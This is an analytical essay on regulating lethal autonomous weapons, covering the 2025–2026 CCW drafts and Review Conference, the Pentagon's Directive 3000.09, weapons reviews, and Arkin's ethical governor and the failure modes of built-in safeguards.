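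The dignity argument, if it holds, applies only to attacks on people, because objects such as radars have no dignity. It also fits poorly with the ICRC's proposed rule, which would forbid autonomous attacks on a soldier on foot but allow them on a tank with four soldiers inside, even though those four have as much dignity. The ICRC's reasons for this distinction are mainly legal and practical.

### What a treaty would ban and what it would limit

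Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. By 2021, Brazil, Chile and Mexico had proposed banning autonomous weapons that lacked human control or were too complex for a person to understand or explain (Human Rights Watch, 2021). An informal group of ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, had called for a ban on those that were not predictable enough and those that targeted people.

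The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses the difficulty of knowing how machine-learning software will behave. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* points out that even the people who wrote a learning program may be unable to follow how it reaches its decisions, so the best way to find out how it behaves is to watch what it does. With a weapon, such trial and error can kill people. A ban could require users to understand how the software reaches its decisions or only to predict its effects. The two tests can give different results, since an image classifier that nobody can explain may still have quite predictable effects in a stretch of sea that holds only warships. The December draft uses the second test. It prohibits using a weapon if its users cannot foresee and contain the effects of an attack as far as humanitarian law demands in that situation, so a weapon that passes the test at sea might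 still be prohibited in a town.

The second ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to forbid the development and use of any autonomous weapon that is designed or used in such a way that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers it, or whose target profile represents a person. The CCW's rules on landmines have used the same phrase since 1980. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to criminals, to armed groups, and to police, who may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

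That explains the case of the tank better than dignity does. A tank remains a military object when its crew surrenders, and soldiers who walk away from it with their hands up no longer match the profile of a tank. But a surrendering soldier on foot may look to a sensor much like one who is still fighting. The tank's crew are still in danger, since a missile already in flight will hit the tank whether or not they have got clear, but the risk of mistake is lower.

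The second tier would limit the types of target the remaining weapons could attack, and the area, duration and scale of each attack. The ICRC would confine them to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, warships and tanks. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may have returned to its ordinary route by the time the weapon finds it. The restriction would make an army that moves its soldiers in buses safer from autonomous weapons than one that uses armoured vehicles. The ICRC accepts this military disadvantage in order to reduce passenger deaths.

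### The December 2025 draft, measure by measure

From 2024 to 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group, which held thirty days of formal meetings. He gave it a "rolling text" to revise from session to session. The December 2025 version says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure this through five measures, among others. The example of the munition that hunts truck-mounted rocket launchers shows roughly what each measure would require.

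Measure A puts the weapon under a responsible chain of command. A human being must assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets. States must also ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". An officer would have to consider the launch, but the measure does not require that officer to look at the truck before the weapon hits it.

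Measure B requires that those responsible be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects adequately. The draft would achieve this by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself. These restrictions determine how many lookalike trucks the munition encounters, but the draft sets no figures for any of them. A state could call a week-long search of a whole province "limited", and other states could base an objection only on the word "adequately".

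Measure C stops the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during operation. If the munition found no launchers, it could not start treating fuel tankers as targets. The measure does not define how large a change must be to count as significant.

Under measure D of the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition with a timer and no radio link would comply. The draft therefore allows a technical safeguard to replace a supervisor who can call the weapon back.

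To reduce the danger to civilians, Measure E confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC reads this as its own restriction to objects that are military by nature. But the wording is less exact, and a state might well argue that a requisitioned bus is a military object while soldiers are in it.

None of the five measures requires anyone to approve a particular strike. The half-hour search of a quiet road could satisfy them all if it had a suitable perimeter and a timer, though Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it. The draft also asks states to test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias. Nearly all of this happens before launch, so human control in the draft consists largely of preparation, followed by one person's judgement.

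### What the final report kept and lost

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2026), lists a new rolling text of 5 June, a draft report circulated on 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. The chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted the report by consensus on Friday 4 September, but delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The table shows what happened to the main provisions.

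| Provision | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The chair described the final requirement as "control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrowed to humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Still in the July draft, gone from the final report |
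| Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Restrictions on all four | Still in the July draft, and not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch reports |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change without human intervention | Still in the text on the last evening |
| Perimeter and military objects | Both required | The restriction on targets was gone by July, and the ICRC asked for it back |
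| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Gone from the final report |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned by name | Added by July, gone from the final report |

Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Neither it nor the chair matches each deletion to a state, but the chair's explanations show what the arguments were about. He presented the revised draft on Thursday 3 September. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations could not accept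 "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because it sounded like a treaty. The alternative, "should", might have weakened duties that states already had, so he deleted the paragraph and left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this.

The same draft made a smaller change to the rules on testing. States had been asked to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The new wording required only that these can be understood because, the chair explained, it is difficult to ensure that people understand them. An army could meet this requirement by providing a good manual, even if its officers never read it.

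Switzerland said that Thursday's text was already the minimum needed for moving forward and that further dilution could put the whole package at risk. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability. By the end of the following night, the text no longer included them, and all three countries had let the report pass. Consensus gives every party a veto, but the veto is more useful to a government that would be content with no text at all, because those that wanted a treaty risked losing three years of work if they used it.

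The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's Review Conference, Austria's delegate said that the outcome was well below expectations and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said a few delegations had proposed many changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute". Austria still called the agreed elements a solid basis and wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty from them.

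The word order in the phrase about control may also matter. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and the Turkish delegate later used the phrase "control and human judgment", which attaches it only to judgement. A state could then argue that a timer and a map boundary count as control, as long as a person exercises judgement before launch. Human Rights Watch still summarises the report as requiring human control, so the campaigners have evidently not accepted that reading.

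The other cuts affect some arguments for a treaty more than others. The text kept the requirement of judgement and the provisions on accountability, but it lost the reference to ethics, where the argument from dignity most obviously appeared. That argument may also have lost the support of human rights law. The chair described the final standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat broader than humanitarian law alone, because many lawyers hold that human rights law continues to apply in war. Neither standard would cover a police force using such a weapon in peacetime.

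### What counts as an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25

On the last evening, the chair put on record an interpretation of paragraph 25 of the report, which describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. According to the United Nations transcript, he called the description a "working characterization" based on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' intentions or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

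This reading is broad enough to include a drone that can carry out a whole attack alone, or a ship's gun with an automatic mode, even if its owner's procedures require an operator to approve every strike. Governments therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by changing those procedures. It is less clear whether installing a lock that holds fire until an operator approves would do so, since that might depend on how easily someone could remove the lock.

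The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system makes its own choice does not qualify. The characterisation therefore covers a munition sent to look for tanks but may not cover a salvo against one known column of them. The American directive draws much the same distinction, and tanks that scatter after launch are a problem for both.

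Minutes later Türkiye put on record its understanding that the report creates no legal obligations, that the word "must" refers only to duties each state already has, and that the passages on control should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control". It did not want the work to be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Soon afterwards, Austria called the same text a solid basis for negotiating a binding instrument. A post from the Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, concludes that the final report "does little more than reiterate" existing humanitarian law. That seems right about the rules themselves, but the agreement on what the rules are about is newer, and a later treaty could use it.

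### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had been growing for a year. At the expert group's session in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's 128. Halfway through the Review Conference, the count had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

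The last figure is not quite comparable with the others because Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Being open to negotiations commits a government to less than declaring itself ready for them. The trend is still clear, but a body that works by consensus limits what it can achieve.

The UN General Assembly has no such rule and can adopt a resolution by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that a resolution in the 2025 session called on the convention's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The General Assembly's 2025 text also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Such resolutions show how much support there is but do not bind states to any limits on weapons.

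In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. In August 2026 they renewed their appeal and described the Review Conference as the clearest path to starting negotiations. The expert group had asked the conference to endorse its elements and to decide by consensus what should come next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

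Supporters of a binding treaty did not get a mandate to negotiate one. After five days of talks that ended on Saturday 21 November, the parties told the expert group to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is done. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as these two countries.

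Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision as diluted and said it delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Human Rights Watch found the results "disappointing", as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports.

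The Swiss reading has some merit. The group previously had to formulate the elements of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing, and this one, as written, goes further. But postponing the question of legal force will affect the drafting. Governments can accept strict wording if they expect a voluntary framework, but those that fear a treaty have reason to contest every "shall", as some did in September. Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. The states that want a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere without a Russian or American veto, but neither country would then have to join it.

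## The case that existing law and military judgement are enough

Governments that resist a treaty mostly argue that commanders must already obey the law of war, whatever weapon they use. They say a special rule for autonomous weapons would either repeat existing duties or forbid attacks that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. In their view, states should review their own weapons and leave the rest to trained officers. The United States has published its review procedure in a Pentagon directive, which a defence official has misdescribed.

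### Lawful effects, whatever the form of control

Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that humanitarian law binds people and not machines. Supporters conclude that a person must judge each attack, while opponents conclude that the machine doesn't need to judge anything. An artillery shell cannot weigh proportionality, but nobody thinks that makes it unlawful. The officer who fires the shell weighs proportionality, knowing roughly what the shell will do. The Pentagon's law of war manual applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons.

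On this view, a weapon's legality depends mostly on where and how people use it. Michael Schmitt, then a law professor at the US Naval War College, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful in a remote desert with no civilians. Sending the same weapon down a busy road would be an indiscriminate attack, which the law already forbids.

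The comparison with artillery is probably the best part of the case. Existing law lets a battery shell a patch of woodland where an officer has good reason to think rocket launchers are hiding, as long as the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Nobody in the battery sees the launchers, and the shells explode on whatever is there. A munition that searched the same wood and dived only at something shaped like a launcher would probably do less damage, yet the stricter accounts of human control would forbid the munition and allow the shelling. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the officer chose the wood, whereas a munition may search a whole district. Limiting the search area would answer that objection without requiring someone to approve each strike.

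The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a broader case against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected autonomy to arrive gradually, as engineers automated one weapon function after another. No single step would be the obvious one to forbid, so a ban would be hard to define and even harder to enforce. They also expected the states most likely to build such weapons to be the least likely to respect a ban. They wanted the United States and its allies to develop standards through their own reviews and explain them publicly, so that shared norms could grow out of practice.

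The objection that a ban would bind only those who obey it is not enough to reject one, because existing humanitarian law has the same limit and no one proposes to repeal it. The argument also needs the premise that a state would lose more by keeping to a ban than it loses by obeying the present rules. That could be true if, for example, the enemy can jam the radio links that supervised weapons depend on. A more serious objection is that a ban would be hard to police. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting.

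### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

Anderson and Waxman also warned that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths by stopping states from developing more precise weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already argued that a robot could hold its fire for longer than a soldier, since it does not need to protect itself and does not act from fear or revenge. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States listed more modest benefits, such as munitions that deactivate themselves if they miss and software that shows commanders where civilians are. Both are real benefits, but neither requires a weapon that selects its own targets. In September 2026 the Russian delegate spoke of "big advantages" that could significantly reduce harm, according to an automatic UN transcript, but offered no figures.

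The claim is plausible for a single strike but may fail for a whole war, because a cheaper and safer weapon may lead armies to attack more often. Suppose that artillery kills one civilian for every ten attacks and an autonomous munition kills one for every twenty. An army that replaces 100 artillery attacks with 100 munitions reduces expected civilian deaths from ten to five. If the munitions are so convenient that the army launches 300, expected deaths rise to fifteen. All 300 attacks might be lawful, since proportionality applies to each attack separately.

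Anderson and Waxman addressed a similar worry, that governments will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. They replied that the same is true of every technology that protects soldiers, including armour and long-range missiles, and that nobody wants to ban those. This is a fair point, but the humanitarian argument still depends on how armies will behave once they have the weapons, which accuracy tests cannot establish.

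### Where Washington, Moscow and Ankara differ

The United States, Russia and Türkiye all take existing humanitarian law as the standard, but they disagree about how much work it still needs. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said states should decide for themselves what form it takes. On that basis, a state could describe almost any arrangement as human control, and other states would have little ground to object.

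The American delegate said the expert group needed time to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and when and how states should review weapons they have modified. The United States suggested subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. The United States thus conceded more than Russia did. If experts need several more years to establish how the rules apply, commanders presumably cannot yet get clear answers from them in every case.

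Türkiye took the narrowest view of its obligations. Its delegate pointed out that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed rules on choosing targets. The delegate said that joining the consensus on the report did not mean accepting that its wording reflected customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. The delegate added that the report did not require anyone to share source code or training data.

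Russia is a party to the Protocol, but the United States and Türkiye are not. The three governments therefore do not all mean quite the same rules when they appeal to existing law. Many of the Protocol's rules bind everyone as customary law, but lawyers dispute which ones and in what detail.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The central requirement of *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that these weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate them must also act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

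The directive does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgement here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person can assess the area and launch the weapon, which may then operate alone. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the rewrite that the phrase "in the loop" was not in the 2012 policy, and it is not in the 2023 text either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also corrects a number of news reports by stating that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

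The confusion extends to the Pentagon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe what American forces do at present, but the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that have nobody in the loop.

The directive adds a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on its intended use. The examples in the table are invented.

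| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches a road for any rocket launcher | Yes | The software selects the target |
| The same munition, with an operator who can veto | Yes | Supervision exempts a weapon only when it defends something |
| Munition sent at one launcher that an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous, if nobody intends to use it in an autonomous mode |
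| Ship's gun that shoots down a volley of missiles while a sailor supervises | No | Supervised defence of a crewed vessel against objects |
| Gun at a base that fires automatically at approaching people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Jammer that selects and disables enemy drones without destroying them | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

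Three officials conduct each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the first review, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement, takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and will keep the weapon to the time and area its users intended. By the second review, the weapon must have been tested in realistic conditions, including against tricks an enemy might use. The officials also check that operators have proper training and a clear way to switch functions off, and that someone will watch for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures.

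This list is demanding but gives no figure for acceptable error. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. Officials could therefore comply with the directive whether they approved or rejected a munition that goes wrong once in a hundred launches.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The requirement of human judgement still applies, but senior officials no longer have to check whether the weapon meets it. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as summarised by AGORA, requires the department to give notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

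The emphasis on intended use is a weak point. A drone that could carry out a whole attack alone can avoid senior review if the department intends operators to choose its targets. The UN expert group took the opposite approach in September, when its chair said that only a system's capabilities mattered. The directive still forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without approval. That may well be enough in peacetime, but a hard-pressed unit whose drones keep losing their radio links might let them choose their own targets, which may take only a change of menu setting.

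### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and requires the Pentagon to review the text every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, which makes an entirely secret revision unlikely.

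The memorandum could support either a stricter or a looser directive. It calls for reliable and controllable systems and for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify whether the senior review is one of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), an earlier Pentagon order that told AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. There is no public evidence that anyone has relaxed the directive, but these statements give some reason to expect that someone will try.

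### National reviews, and software that changes afterwards

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group took its name, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This binds only parties to the Protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Türkiye says it will conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. Each state judges its own weapons, and the Protocol does not require it to publish the result.

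Such a review works well for a rifle, which will behave much the same next year as it does today. Suppose engineers retrain a munition's software every month because the enemy keeps changing how it camouflages its launchers. After a year the munition may recognise launchers it used to miss, but it may also have begun to confuse them with some kind of farm vehicle, and the lawyers who approved the original version will not have reviewed either change.

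The Pentagon allows such changes. Its directive requires proof, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct faults. It deals with the legal difficulty by requiring a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Each version is compared with the approved one, not the previous month's, so twelve small changes can add up to a substantial one. A new enemy tactic can also take a weapon outside its approval, even if the code stays the same. But somebody has to notice and raise the matter, because the working group that advises on whether a weapon needs senior review does so when one of the services or defence agencies asks.

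Other states have not agreed on even this kind of rule. France, like the United States, listed the review of modified systems among the matters that the expert group had left unresolved. This is a problem for the argument that national reviews make new rules unnecessary, since governments have not agreed when a review is due. Opponents of a treaty can fairly answer that technical guidance on reviews would fix this without a ban.

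### Withdrawal, secrecy and the word "appropriate"

A government can withdraw a policy as easily as it adopted it. The June memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security, along with its accompanying guidance. States can also leave treaties. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But they had to do so openly and then wait six months, whereas a deputy secretary can replace a directive by signing a new one.

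Domestic law would be harder to undo than a directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a draft defence bill that would write the senior review and the phrase about human judgement into statute, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would also require systems to allow supervision, include some means of intervening and keep records of how they selected targets. On a strict reading, a munition with no radio link would fail these requirements, though it might meet the directive's. The bill would leave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought that a law making people central to decisions about force would make a difference.

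The objection that weapons reviews are secret is harder to answer. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. It has a reason for secrecy, since an enemy who learns how a weapon recognises its targets can learn to deceive it. Congress is due to receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The report gives American legislators some oversight but does little for other governments, which are supposed to rely on these reviews in place of a treaty and cannot see them.

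NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit, published that October, in which the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The principles come from a 2021 memo that carries less weight than the directive, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The findings still weaken the case for relying on internal policy, although the auditors' access shows that the department is open to some scrutiny.

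The word "appropriate" deliberately has no agreed definition. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the American mission to the UN explained that the right level of human judgement varies with the environment. Crootof's defence of the word "meaningful" also applies to "appropriate", since the law of war already relies on imprecise words such as "excessive". But other states and international courts can dispute what counts as excessive, while the Pentagon interprets its own directive. The June memorandum leaves that arrangement in place. Nguyen and Horowitz note in their assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that accountability for military AI rests with the chain of command, not outside regulators.

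The defenders are right that a level of control suited to a munition searching for targets along a road would suit a ship's gun badly. But a standard can vary and still have a minimum, which might require whoever launches a weapon to have recent information about the whole area it will search. The directive comes closest to setting a minimum where it confines attacks to a certain time and area, but those limits depend on what the commander intends, and the time limit could be as long as a week.

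## The case for safeguards built into the weapon

Treaties and Pentagon directives work only if commanders follow them. Some engineers therefore propose writing the law of war into the weapon's software, so that it would block an unlawful attack even if everyone in the chain of command missed the problem. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding in the late 2000s.

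### Why Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin hypothesised that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do, though he did not expect them to be perfect. His argument begins with how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

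Arkin gives several reasons besides the absence of fear and revenge. Robots may have better sensors than people and can combine more sources of information in the time available. They should also be less prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts the story they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, believing it was a fighter descending to attack, though the ship's own system showed it climbing. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their abuses, even if it never fired a weapon.

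### The governor, check by check

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Its name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine's speed within bounds. If the software proposes a lethal action, the governor either allows it or replaces it with a harmless one, such as continuing the patrol.

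The governor permits an attack only if this whole expression is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ (D ≤ Dmax(N))

A means that there is a military need for lethal force, and that someone has authorised it for the mission and accepted responsibility. λ is the perception system's certainty that the target is what it appears to be, such as an enemy combatant, and τ is a threshold set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may manoeuvre for a better look but may not fire.

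Each F is a prohibition. The program turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into statements such as "target is near a cultural landmark", and it blocks the attack if even one prohibition applies. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in a permanent store, which can be changed only with two-key permission. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire, go in a temporary store for each mission. Each O is an obligation set by those orders, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and at least one must apply for an attack to go ahead, even if no prohibition blocks it.

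The last check concerns collateral damage, D. The program starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would cause the least unintended harm. If that harm exceeds the limit, Dmax, it tries a weaker weapon. Dmax depends on N, the target's military necessity on a scale from 1 to 5. At 1 the table allows no collateral damage, at 2 a low level, at 3 and 4 a medium level and at 5 a high one. Whoever rates a target 5 has therefore already largely decided whether the attack is proportionate. Arkin and colleagues call the table's values purely hypothetical.

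An attack requires positive evidence that the target is an enemy, but a prohibition blocks the attack only if there is positive evidence that the prohibition applies. If no map or sensor reports a hospital, the condition "target is near a hospital" never becomes true, and as far as the published algorithm shows, the governor operates as if there were no hospital.

Operators can also overrule the governor, because each rule has a flag that lets them switch it off. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a companion program that advises operators on their responsibility before a mission, and consider the possible consequences of such overrides. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

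### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that by default attacked any enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside a zone where the drone was allowed to fire. The program classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which triggered a prohibition on attacking, so the governor blocked the attack.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the orders required it. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and found one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both. The bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi, which the table allowed.

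These tests show that the logic works when it receives correct facts. The simulator supplied those facts, and Arkin and colleagues describe accurate identification of targets in the fog of war as "a major assumption" of the research. The weapon data were invented too. According to Hyman, the Army's grant was worth $300,000 over three years, and Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would use the result.

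### Simpler safeguards and how each one fails

Weapons in service rely on simpler limits, several of which also appear in the UN drafts.

| Safeguard | What it measures | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic fence | The position of the weapon or target | Attacks outside a set area | False satellite signals shift the measured position, or the blast crosses the boundary |
| Time limit | Time since activation | Attacks based on old information | The situation changes early, or someone restarts the clock |
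| No-strike list | Distance from the aim point to listed sites | Attacks on known hospitals, schools and monuments | The list is out of date or missing, or the protected object moves |
| Restricted target types | The match between sensor data and a profile | Attacks on other kinds of object | Decoys and lookalikes match the profile |
| Confidence threshold | The software's score for its own identification | Attacks on doubtful matches | The score is high but the identification is wrong |
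| Self-deactivation | A timer, a low battery or an internal fault | Later attacks by a stray weapon | The mechanism breaks |
| Recall link | Whether an abort signal has arrived | Attacks that an operator sees are wrong | The enemy jams the link, or the operator notices too late |

In 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off in a hurry and the crew did not have the list loaded. This supports Arkin in one respect, since software that checked the aim point against the list would probably have prevented the human error, but the software would also have needed the list to be loaded.

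Self-deactivation depends on reliable hardware. Israel's M85 bomblets had a self-destruct fuse, and tests suggested that about 1 per cent would fail to explode. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, specialists who examined the strike sites put the figure closer to 10 per cent.

A confidence threshold is easy to misread because the share of wrong choices also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a munition is designed to attack rocket launchers, and at the chosen threshold its software accepts 90 per cent of real launchers and 1 per cent of ordinary trucks. In a trial with 100 of each, it would accept 90 launchers and one truck, so nearly 99 per cent of its choices would be right. On a road with 200 trucks for every launcher, the same software at the same threshold would accept an average of 2 trucks for every 0.9 launchers, so about two-thirds of its choices would be wrong.

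Designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses the recall link. If it continues its mission, an enemy can remove the safeguard by jamming the link. If it aborts, jamming defeats the weapon, so an army under heavy jamming has a strong reason to set it to continue.

### An armoured vehicle beside an ambulance

Suppose a munition is searching for armoured troop carriers and finds one that a mine has disabled. An ambulance has stopped nine metres away. The carrier's three crew members have climbed out. Two are badly wounded, and the third is waving a pale shirt.

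The troop carrier is well inside the geofence, and the nearest hospital on the no-strike list is three kilometres away. The munition is forty minutes into a two-hour limit, and self-deactivation is not due. Troop carriers are a permitted target type, and the software scores this one at 0.97, above the threshold of 0.90. The recall link works, but the operator is watching another screen. Each safeguard has measured its own quantity correctly, and the munition attacks the carrier.

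The ethical governor would work better if it could recognise the ambulance. This is mostly a measurement problem, since a better camera will find a red cross more often. Shape alone may mislead, because some armies build armoured ambulances on the same hull as their troop carriers, as the United States did with the M113. Crews also sometimes cover the emblem for camouflage.

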